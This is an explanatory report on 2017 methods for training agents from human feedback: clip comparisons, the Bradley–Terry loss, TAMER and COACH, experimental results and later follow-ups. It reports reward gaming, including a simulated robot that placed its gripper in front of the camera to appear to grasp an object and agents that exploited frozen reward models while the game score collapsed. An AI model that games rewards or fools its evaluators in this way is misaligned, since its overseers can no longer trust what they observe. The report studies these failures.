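# Deep learning from human feedback in 2017: three methods and how soon they were reproduced or matched

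## What was known about training agents from human feedback before June 2017?

Learning from human feedback means training a computer program, or a robot it controls, from people's judgments of its behaviour instead of a score that a programmer wrote in advance. In 2017 three research groups published methods of this kind within four months. In June, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, described how to train agents from people's choices between short video clips. In July, a robotics group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a method for choosing which pairs of driving trajectories to show a person. In September, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin, used a trainer's live ratings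 to teach a program to play the video game Bowling.

All three methods had precedents. Researchers had been training agents on human ratings for well over a decade, and on human comparisons since at least 2011, though on much smaller problems.

### Policies, rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and responds with an action. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy, which here is usually a neural network. Ordinarily, the environment also returns a number after each action, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. The formula that produces this number is called the reward function, and it is the designers' only way to tell the agent what they want.

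Somebody has to write the reward formula, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, so the designer writes a formula that only roughly captures the goal, and the algorithm maximises that. For example, if the reward rises as the camera detects fewer crumbs, the robot can increase it by pointing the camera at the wall instead of wiping the table.

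Writing a reward by hand can be difficult even for a harmless behaviour like a backflip, which anyone can recognise but few people can express as a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the June method, reports that staff spent two hours writing a reward to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips. They multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor built from height and two other terms. The robot did flip, but they judged its flips much less elegant than those of a robot they had trained on human comparisons.

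One workaround is for a person to demonstrate the task. The agent then either copies the behaviour or infers a reward from it. This fails when no person can perform the task, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

The other way is to have people judge the agent's behaviour. They can't judge all of it, because modern systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Researchers therefore use a limited number of human judgments to train a reward model, which Christiano and colleagues call a reward predictor, to predict how good an observation or action is. The learning algorithm then maximises the prediction as if it were a real reward. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) point out that this separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it.

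### Why test on tasks that already have a score?

The June experiments used two families of benchmark. The Atari tasks are video games from the 1970s and 1980s, run in the Arcade Learning Environment, where the agent sees the screen and chooses the controls. The MuJoCo tasks, named after their physics simulator, use simulated robots such as Hopper, a single leg, and Ant, a body on four legs. Each task comes with a programmed score, which this report calls the true reward. It is derived from the game score in Atari and is a simple function of distances, positions and velocities in the robot tasks.

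Testing human feedback on tasks that already have a reward function lets experimenters measure how well it works. They can hide the true reward from the agent, train it on human judgments alone, and then use the true reward to score its performance. They can train a second agent on the true reward and see how far the first falls short. They can also replace the person with a program that answers every question using the true reward. This synthetic feedback makes it practical to repeat an experiment many times, but it lacks a person's lapses and misunderstandings. A backflip has no true reward, so people can only judge it by watching the video.

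### Ratings while the agent acts

In the older of the two traditions, a trainer watches the agent and rates its current behavior. The best-known system is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone first presented in 2008. TAMER fits a reward model to the trainer's positive and negative signals and always takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not look ahead, so the ratings have to reflect an action's long-run consequences. Because people react a fraction of a second late, TAMER spreads each rating over the last few actions.

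According to Warnell and colleagues, the method had worked only in low-dimensional settings, where a small set of numbers describes the whole situation. By contrast, two Atari frames at the resolution they used contain 51,200 numbers.

In January 2017, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They set out to show that TAMER wrongly assumes a trainer rates an action the same way however the agent has been behaving. Online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal, rating each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers had scripted the dog so that its early behaviour differed between groups, but in the last of three rounds it always took the same mediocre route. People who had seen the dog perform badly gave the first step of that route +9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 from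 people who had already seen the mediocre route twice and −10.8 from people who had seen the dog perform well.

COACH therefore treats a rating as an estimate of what reinforcement learning calls the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the future reward to expect if the agent carries on as usual. A positive rating then means "better than you normally do". COACH needs no reward model at all: each rating directly raises or lowers the probability of the recent actions.

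The robot test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled machine with a camera, which learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them on the same robot and failed on the two that combined simpler skills. This evidence is thin because the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, the results are qualitative, and the researchers had built the image features by hand around the colours of one pink ball and one cylinder with an orange top. The convergence in COACH's name also needs qualifying. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), co-written by one of COACH's inventors, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including feedback in the form of the advantage, which it was designed for.

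Numerical ratings only work if the trainer keeps to one scale, which people are bad at doing. In a side experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues trained TAMER to stay put near a ball by giving it a burst of many quick rewards. When they later rewarded it once more for staying, the robot drove off. The single reward was a smaller number than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving forward.

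### Comparisons of trajectories

Comparisons require less of a person, who only has to say which of two behaviors is better. A group at Université Paris-Sud studied them because of swarm robotics, where a designer can tell whether the whole swarm behaves well but doesn't know what reward each robot should get. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), the robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The software then fits a score to the rankings and uses it to propose the next policy. In a simulated maze, this method needed an average of 39 demonstrations to reach the goal, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's rankings directly instead of a fitted score. A rule stood in for the expert, preferring whichever run got closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

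A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, added a criterion for picking the demonstration whose ranking would be most useful. They tested it on two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting the dose of a cancer drug. After about 15 rankings, again made by a fixed rule, it matched a method that had started from a full expert demonstration.

In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues then allowed for a user who makes mistakes. They report using about 30 comparisons for a grid world of 25 squares, two for balancing a pole on a cart, 15 for keeping a simulated bicycle upright, and 10 to 24 for teaching a small humanoid robot, the Nao, to reach a target pose. A program with adjustable error rates stood in for the user in the grid world and the pole task.

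In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) used comparisons of short runs that began from the same state, which are quicker to judge than whole runs. The system had to be able to restart from a chosen state. The comparisons came from their own statistical model, not from people.

Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as the Paris work of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback is close to Wilson's. They claim the scale is new, with physical tasks that have dozens of degrees of freedom, Atari games played from the screen, and neural networks in place of scores linear in "hand-coded features". The term "hand-coded" seems fair for Wilson's policies and the nine features of the pole task, but it is wrong for *APRIL*, where the software built its features by clustering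 the agent's own sensor and motor readings and recording the share of time spent in each cluster. *APRIL* was limited instead by its linear score. The gap in scale is still large. Success with a couple of dozen rankings of whole runs, on a problem with two input variables, gives little reason to expect success on a screen full of pixels.

### From comparisons to scores

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs numbers, so comparisons between runs have to be converted into scores. In 2011 and 2012 the Paris group required the preferred run to outscore the other by a fixed margin and penalized each violation. In 2014 they assumed that a user always answers correctly when the gap between two scores exceeds some threshold, and that below it the chance of a correct answer falls steadily to one half as the gap narrows.

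The June 2017 method uses an older formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5. If the scores differ by 1, the probability of preferring the higher-scoring option is about 0.73, rising to about 0.88 for a difference of 2 and about 0.95 for a difference of 3. Chess ratings use the same principle to turn the gap between two players' ratings into the odds of a win. The score for a clip of behaviour is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps, so a 20-step clip that earns 0.05 more per step than the clip it is compared with has a score 1 higher.

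The person's choices are known but the scores are not, so training fits the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore show that one clip is better than another, but not whether either is good.

### Reproduction, match and parallel result

Whether anyone else obtained the June result depends on what "obtained" means, so the rest of this report uses three terms for its different senses.

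A *reproduction* is a new implementation or rerun of the same method on the same tasks that reaches the reported result. For example, someone reproduces the June method's Hopper result by writing new code, collecting 700 human comparisons as the original team did, and scoring close to the published score. A reproduction is partial if it covers only some of the tasks or uses only synthetic feedback. The TAMER run on the TurtleBot was not a reproduction, because the five behaviours were new.

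A *match* is a result by another group, using its own method, that equals or beats the original on the same task with comparable feedback. The Paris group's 2014 pole-balancing result is roughly a match for Wilson's of 2012. It needed two comparisons, while Wilson's method had needed about 15 by Akrour and colleagues' count. An agent that beats the June score at Pong after training on the game's own points is not a match, because its result isn't evidence about learning from people.

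A *parallel result* has the same aim as the original but a different method, task or kind of feedback, and it neither confirms nor refutes the original. Deep TAMER, for example, also trained a deep network on human judgments to play an Atari game, but its judgments were ratings and its game, Bowling, is not among the seven in the June paper. If Deep TAMER had failed, that would have been no reason to doubt the June result, but the failure of a careful reproduction would have been.

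## How did the June 2017 method learn from comparisons of clips?

Christiano and colleagues trained two neural networks side by side, a policy and a reward model. Three processes run in parallel:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A selection program cuts pairs of short clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person, who says which clip is better.
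3. Another program refits the reward model to the answers so far and passes the updated model to the policy's learning algorithm.

These processes run in parallel, so the agent keeps practising while the person decides. In the backflip experiment, the evaluator spent less than an hour, and OpenAI reports that the simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience in the meantime. The 900 comparisons, each between two 1.5-second clips, covered about 45 minutes of that experience.

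### Training the policy on predicted reward

At every step the reward model's prediction replaces the environment's reward, so in principle any standard learning algorithm would work. But the reward model keeps changing, and behaviour that earned a high prediction early in training may earn a low one later. The researchers therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Others had already used these methods successfully with changing rewards.

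For the Atari games, they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which plays 16 copies of the game at once. A2C also trains an estimate of expected future reward, which is V(s) in COACH's advantage formula. After every five steps, it makes actions that turned out better than this estimate more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. For the simulated robots, they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

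The researchers kept the usual settings for both algorithms except TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions. TRPO normally relies on limiting the size of each update to keep the agent exploring. If the reward changes after the agent has stopped varying its actions, the agent may never try the behaviour that is now rewarded. The bonus makes this less likely.

### What the person sees and answers

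The person watches two clips side by side and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell". Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, and they took 3 to 5 seconds on an average pair.

Christiano and colleagues described the goal of each task to the contractors in a sentence or two of English, and the contractors applied that description to several hundred or several thousand pairs of clips. The instructions, printed in the paper, were to choose the clip in which "better things happen", with a list of what counted as better in each task. For Hopper, the middle of the robot should move to the right, and its height only breaks ties. For Ant, standing upright comes first, and speed breaks ties. Before judging Atari clips,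 contractors had to play the game for five minutes.

The instructions also required contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, even if it came from the middle of a game and one agent started in a much better position than the other. Having only one life left did not count against an agent. A clip that started after the agent had died counted as average play, but a clip that showed the death counted as definitely bad.

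The researchers chose the clip length by timing raters. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, so slightly longer clips took almost no extra time to compare. Beyond a certain length, the time per comparison grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun.

### From a choice to a loss

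The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the sum of predicted rewards over a clip as the clip's score. Write r̂(o, a) for the reward model's prediction after observation o and action a, and let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of r̂ over all steps of clip 1 and clip 2. Then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

For example, suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 in the first clip and 1.0 in the second. Since exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731. Reward in the first step of a clip counts as much as reward in the last, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when something good happens within the two seconds.

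The reward model is trained by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicted the recorded answers:

loss = −Σ [ μ(1) ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ(2) ln P(clip 2 preferred) ].

The loss sums over all stored comparisons. The pair (μ(1), μ(2)) encodes the person's answer: (1, 0) for clip 1, (0, 1) for clip 2 and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, choosing clip 1 adds −ln 0.731 = 0.31 to the loss, while choosing clip 2 adds −ln 0.269 = 1.31. Training changes the network's weights to raise the chosen clip's sum of predicted rewards relative to the other's, or to bring the two sums closer together after a tie.

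Each answer applies to a whole clip and doesn't show which step made it better. The reward model can only learn this from many comparisons of clips that share similar frames. In Pong, if the evaluator keeps preferring clips in which the ball gets past the opponent, the model predicts higher reward for the frames those clips have in common, including the frames just before the point. OpenAI published videos with a bar showing the predicted approval at each moment, and reported that the agents had learned to anticipate rewards in Pong and Breakout and to value oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest.

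### The assumption that one answer in ten is random

According to the formula, a person almost never errs when two clips differ greatly. Real people press the wrong key now and then, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that with a probability of 10% the person answers at random, which changes the prediction to

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5.

The adjustment changes the example's 0.731 only slightly, to 0.708. It has a much larger effect when the sums differ by 10 and the contractor picks the worse clip by mistake. The plain formula gives this answer a probability of 0.000045, which adds 10 to the loss. The adjusted formula never gives an answer a probability below 0.05, so the mistake adds 3.0, even if the sums differ by 100.

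Training adjusts the reward model's weights according to the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap narrows. Under the plain formula, the slope for the mistaken answer is almost exactly 1, the maximum, so this one mistake affects the weights as much as any single answer can. The adjusted formula reduces the slope to about 0.0008. Correct answers with the same gap push the weights the other way, but only weakly, because the reward model already predicts them. Balancing the mistake would take about 22,000 correct answers under the plain formula, four times the 5,500 comparisons that a person gave in an Atari run, but only 19 under the adjusted formula.

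The drawback of this protection is that the adjusted formula discounts a person's correct answer as heavily as a mistaken one when the reward model confidently disagrees with it. A single comparison doesn't show whether the model or the person is wrong.

Earlier work handled errors differently. Wilson and colleagues allowed for mistakes only when two runs were hard to tell apart. Akrour and colleagues assumed that a user never errs when the gap in quality exceeds a certain threshold. They recognised that, under this rule, one abnormally large mistake could permanently rule out the correct scoring function, so they let the threshold vary from answer to answer.

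### Preventing the reward model from memorising answers

The layer sizes in the paper's appendix imply that the Atari reward model has more than 60,000 weights, which is a lot to fit to a few thousand comparisons. The model also trains on the same comparisons repeatedly. According to the appendix, it typically trains on one label for every ten steps the agent takes. The agent trained for 50 million steps, so each of 5,500 labels is used about 900 times on average. A network trained like this can memorise the labels without learning what makes a clip good.

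To detect whether the model is memorising its training comparisons, the method keeps a fraction 1/e of all comparisons, about 37%, out of training. It also uses ℓ2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and adjusts the penalty's strength during training to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the training loss is 0.40, the held-out loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. A higher value is a sign of memorising, so the penalty should be stronger, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is stopping the model from learning what it could. For Atari, the method also uses dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's outputs at each training step.

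### Three reward models and the choice of clips

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and, on average, a fraction 1/e (about 37%) are left out. The left-out comparisons were probably used as the held-out set, though this isn't stated in the paper. The program puts the three networks' predictions on a common scale, then gives the agent their average.

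The ensemble also helps to decide which clips to show. The selection program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs from the agent's latest behaviour. Each network predicts which clip the person will prefer, and the program keeps the pairs on which the three predictions vary most. Suppose the networks put the probability that the left clip wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and at 0.5 each for another. Both pairs average 0.5, but the program picks the first, because the person's answer will show that at least one network is wrong, whereas the clips in the second pair may be equally good. OpenAI's announcement says the agent asks about the pairs "where it's most uncertain", which is slightly misleading, since the program never prioritises a pair that all three networks put at 0.5.

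Christiano and colleagues call this rule a crude approximation and admit it made results worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would help the agent, as Akrour and colleagues had tried to do in *APRIL*, but left this to future work. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues went back to choosing clips at random in a 2018 follow-up from the same two laboratories, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, because the ensemble's estimates had brought no improvement and had slowed down the reward model's updates.

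### Putting the predicted reward on a fixed scale

Since only differences between scores affect the loss, the program is free to shift the predictions to an average of zero.

The method also fixes the spread of the predicted rewards. Tripling every reward leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged but alters the probabilities in the formula, so the fitted size of the rewards depends partly on how consistently people answer. That is a problem for training a policy, because algorithms such as A2C work well only with rewards of roughly the size researchers tuned them for. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predictions to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, which let them keep the Atari settings that worked with the real score. Ibarz and colleagues kept 0.05 and described deep reinforcement learning as "very sensitive to the reward scale".

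### When to ask

An untrained reward model produces arbitrary rewards, and a policy that trains on them can learn bad behavior that later training never corrects. So in Atari, people (or the synthetic judge) compare 500 pairs of clips from an agent that acts at random, and the reward model makes 200 training passes over these answers before the policy starts to learn.

The questions then continue throughout training, at a falling rate. Early answers matter more because everything the agent learns depends on them, but the agent also keeps reaching situations that no earlier clip contained. Leike and colleagues explain that if the questions stop too soon, the reward model sometimes overestimates the value of unfamiliar situations, and the agent then learns to seek out those situations. In Atari, the rate falls to half its initial level after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million.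 The same schedule was planned for human feedback, but contractors worked at uneven speeds and followed it only approximately.

Because the rate of new comparisons falls, old ones soon outnumber them. If a thousand comparisons show a beginner missing the ball and ten show a competent player, the reward model can reach a low loss even if it predicts the ten badly. For Atari, the program therefore keeps only the latest 3,000 comparisons. By the end of a run with 5,500, it has dropped the oldest 2,500, including all 500 from the random agent.

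| Setting | MuJoCo robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the reward model | Current observation and action | Last four frames, 84 × 84 pixels each |
| Reward model | Two layers of 64 units | Four convolutional layers, then one layer of 64 units |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Comparisons from a random policy at the start | 25% of the total | 500 |
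| Label rate after T frames, relative to the start | 2 million / (T + 2 million) | About 5 million / (T + 5 million), lowered in stages |

### Removing clues about the task

The experiments were meant to show that an agent can learn a task from comparisons alone, so the researchers had to remove anything else that revealed the task. They covered the score, the most obvious clue, with a black rectangle in all seven Atari games, and also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

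The end of an episode is a less obvious clue. Many robot tasks stop when the robot falls over, and the agent then receives no more reward. If the reward is +0.1 per step, a robot that stays up for 200 steps gets a total of 20 and one that falls after 10 steps gets 1, so the agent learns to stay up even though the reward doesn't measure balance. With −0.1 per step, it would learn to fall as soon as possible. Comparisons of equally long clips can't determine which sign is right, because adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the loss. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning code, warns that in some common tasks an algorithm can succeed by learning only this sign. It cites a method for imitating experts that reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations.

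Christiano and colleagues therefore removed all episodes of variable length. In the robot tasks, they replaced the early ending with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent could discover only through the comparisons. In Atari, the game still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over, so it experienced one endless game. When a program judged the clips in place of a human, it treated the end of an episode as a penalty in every game except Pong. The appendix isn't entirely consistent about how episodes ended, because its list of standard Atari settings still includes "life loss ending an episode".

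The standard robot tasks deduct points for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. The researchers removed this deduction because a person can't see torque in a video. This change and the new penalties mean that their robot scores are not directly comparable with scores on the unmodified benchmark.

### What was inherited and what was new

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" builds on work by the Paris group and Wilson's group, and compares its rule for selecting clips to a method that Daniel and colleagues published in 2014. Its main contribution was the larger scale. According to the paper, the more complex tasks required different learning algorithms, reward models and training strategies.

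Short clips are the main practical difference from the Paris work, where the user judged whole runs. Christiano and colleagues estimate that whole runs would take about ten times as much human time per comparison. At 3 to 5 seconds a pair, 5,500 comparisons of clips take between four and a half and eight hours, so the same number of comparisons of whole runs would take at least a working week for a single game.

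Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and prefers whichever short clip looks more like it. Their software used the comparisons to search for that policy directly, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. It also looked for starting points from which two candidate policies would behave differently and ran both from the same point, so any difference between the clips came from the policies or from chance.

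The June 2017 method doesn't restart the robot from the same situation for each clip, so the clips in a pair almost always start differently. This makes people's comparisons harder to interpret. A Hopper clip, for example, may look better only because the robot was already moving fast when the clip began. The reward model can still learn from such a pair because it scores what happens at each step rather than the policy that produced the clip.

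## What did the June 2017 experiments show, and how strong was the evidence?

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on 15 benchmark tasks with the true reward hidden, and then on three behaviours that have no programmed score. They aimed only to come close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward, using far less information. They came close on the simulated robot tasks, but the Atari results were uneven.

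### Eight simulated robots

Five of the eight robot tasks test locomotion: Hopper, the two-legged Walker, Swimmer, Half-Cheetah and Ant. In Reacher, an arm has to bring its tip to a target. A cart has to keep one pole upright in Pendulum and two in Double-pendulum. The researchers included Pendulum because it is about as complex as the tasks in earlier work on human feedback.

The results for each task are averages of five training runs for each amount of synthetic feedback (350, 700 and 1,400 comparisons) and five on the true reward, but the human feedback result comes from a single run with 700 comparisons by a person. At the contractors' usual pace, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour.

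With 700 labels, agents nearly matched the average scores of agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable and varied more. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as effective as synthetic labels generated by a program to equally effective.

On Ant, however, the human labels clearly worked better than the synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to their instructions, which told contractors to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright. This is reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a goal so that the agent doesn't have to reach the goal by chance first. The true reward for Ant also included a simple bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The result was partly due to the researchers, who put standing ahead of speed in the instructions. A contractor who knew only that the robot should move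 fast might not have produced the same result.

The strangest result is that 1,400 synthetic labels worked slightly better than the true reward. The labels were generated from the true reward alone, so they contained no extra information. One of the paper's anonymous conference reviewers called this "highly unexpected" and argued that synthetic comparisons should do strictly worse. The researchers' explanation is that the reward model gives credit to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent learns sooner which behaviour helps. This didn't satisfy the reviewer. The explanation is possible in principle, because a signal that carries less information can still be easier to learn from, but the comparison may not have been fair. The appendix mentions the entropy bonus only for agents that learn from the reward model, which suggests that the true-reward agents trained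 without it. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues concede that the bonus, or a change in the scale of the rewards, might explain the difference. They don't report the obvious check, a true-reward baseline with the same bonus and scale.

### How much can one run show?

Each human-feedback curve, for both the robots and Atari, comes from a single run. This weakens the evidence, because two runs of deep reinforcement learning with identical settings can end with very different scores if they use different random seeds (the numbers that fix the program's random choices).

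Three months after the June paper, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) measured how much the random seed affects results, using the June paper's learning algorithm and one of its robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, they trained TRPO on Half-Cheetah ten times, changing only the seed, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although the groups differed only in their seeds. Islam and Henderson had already reported the seed's effect in August, for TRPO and one other algorithm, in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017).

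Some tasks are much noisier than others. For TRPO's average score on Half-Cheetah, Henderson and colleagues give a 95% interval of 999 to 1,464, or roughly 19% above and below the midpoint. On Hopper, the interval is 2,854 to 3,076, or about 4% above and below. Single runs vary more than these averages.

Noise of this size could easily account for the "slightly better" scores with 1,400 labels on any one task, and for many of the gaps between human and synthetic feedback. But it gives little reason to doubt the main result, because an agent without a useful reward is very unlikely to learn to run by luck, let alone to do well on a set of different robots.

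One of the paper's authors made the comparisons for Reacher and Half-Cheetah because the team was short of time. An author knows what the algorithm needs, so these runs are no evidence that people unfamiliar with it can teach an agent. The evidence for that claim comes from the other six robot tasks and from Atari.

Christiano and colleagues published the results as learning curves, with no table of final scores, so anyone checking a rerun against them has to read values off a graph. The baseline may also differ between implementations. Henderson and colleagues ran three existing implementations of TRPO with the same network and default settings, and the average scores were 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828 on Hopper and 1,939, 834 and 205 on Half-Cheetah. A rerun of the June experiments therefore needs its own true-reward baseline, trained with the same code as the agents compared against it.

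### Seven Atari games

Contractors supplied 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. The amounts of synthetic feedback are less clear. The Atari text lists 350, 700 and 1,400 labels, the same as for the robots, but then discusses results with 3,300. It also compares the human feedback with synthetic feedback that has 40% fewer labels, which would be 3,300. The three smaller numbers are probably left over from the robot experiments. The synthetic and true-reward curves are averages of three runs, not five.

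| Game | Synthetic labels, compared with the true reward | Human labels, where the text singles the game out |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 labels | |
| BeamRider | Equal or close with 3,300 labels | |
| Seaquest | Near the same level in the end, but slower | |
| Qbert | Near the same level in the end, but slower | Agent never beats the first level |
| SpaceInvaders | Never equal, but the agent often passes the first level | |
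| Breakout | Never equal; scores of 20, or 50 with enough labels | |
| Enduro | Hard to learn from either | Better than the true reward |

On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the shortfall but didn't test which of them mattered: contractors made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run by different standards, and they worked at uneven speeds, so too many labels came from a narrow stretch of training.

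Breakout scores were further below the baseline than the phrase "improves substantially" suggests. Mnih and colleagues introduced A3C, of which A2C is a synchronous version, in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They reported a Breakout score of 551.6 after a day of training on the game's own points. Their test procedure was different, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but a score of 20 or 50 is very low beside 551.6.

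In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote more bluntly that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. The paper reports the same for Qbert with human labels. For Breakout, it describes real progress with synthetic labels but gives no score in the text for the human run. The two accounts are compatible if DeepMind's sentence refers only to human feedback.

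Learning Qbert failed with human answers but worked with synthetic labels, so the problem evidently lay in the human answers rather than in the reward model or the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its tiles, may be confusing to judge. Consistent with this, Ibarz and colleagues found in 2018 that reward models trained on human answers missed small differences within a clip, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while models trained on synthetic answers detected them. Over longer stretches of play, though, both kinds of model tracked the score well. The agents in the 2018 study had also learned from human demonstrations, which helped a great deal in this game.

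Enduro, a racing game in which the goal is to pass other cars, is the opposite case. An agent that steers at random rarely passes any, so the true reward gives it almost nothing to learn from early in training. Synthetic feedback has the same problem, because the program rates two clips as equal whenever both earn zero reward. People, however, tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their feedback surpassed the baseline.

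However, the A3C baseline was very weak on Enduro. It scored −82.5 in the 2016 results, while DQN, an older DeepMind algorithm that learns a value for each action, scored 475.6. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their human-trained agent was only comparable to DQN. DeepMind's announcement called the Enduro result "superhuman", which is also less impressive than it sounds. In the 2018 follow-up, Ibarz and colleagues described their own expert's play on Enduro as relatively poor, and every agent they trained on the game beat it.

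In the 2018 experiments, human labels beat synthetic ones only on BeamRider. They were clearly worse on Breakout and Pong, because the annotators' attempts to encourage promising behaviour produced a reward model that didn't match the score. The Ant and Enduro results therefore don't show that people generally shape rewards better than a program.

### Behaviours with no programmed score

Since the method is meant for tasks without a programmed score, Christiano and colleagues also used it to teach three new behaviours, with the same settings as before:

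- Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. It lands upright each time and then flips again.
- Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
- In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. This took about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. The agent drives almost exactly alongside moving cars for a substantial part of the game, but changes in the background confuse it.

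The evidence for these behaviours consists of videos and short descriptions. Nobody counted how many backflips succeeded or repeated the training to see how often it worked. The authors also made the comparisons themselves. (The printed instructions for contractors include an entry for an "even mode" of Enduro, so contractors may have tried it too, but the paper attributes the result to the authors' feedback.) The videos do show that the behaviour is possible, which is most of what matters for a backflip.

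An agent trained on human judgments can learn to fool the people judging it, a failure that a benchmark score would expose. OpenAI's announcement described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth. This experiment isn't in the paper, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often such tricks appeared.

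### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. They used synthetic feedback throughout, with 700 labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari, apart from minor exceptions. They again averaged results over five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari.

The most important change was to collect all the labels at the start of training. Results were poor because the reward model had learned only part of the true reward and had no labels for the agent's later behaviour. In Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because a beginner at Pong loses almost every point, so early clips show much more of what to avoid than of what to aim for.

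Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback during training, not only before it. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that labels on an untrained agent's behaviour aren't enough, because they didn't try labels collected in advance from better play. Other groups tested that later.

Another reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matches the true one. The paper does not measure this directly. A high score shows that the reward model was good enough while new labels kept arriving, but the finished model may still describe the task badly. Ibarz and colleagues tested this in 2018 by freezing finished reward models and training new agents on them from scratch. This did not work significantly better than training the two together in any game, and it was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the new agents found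 behaviour that earned a high predicted reward while the game score collapsed. None of the three was among the seven games from 2017, but the result is a reason not to treat a good agent as proof of a good reward model.

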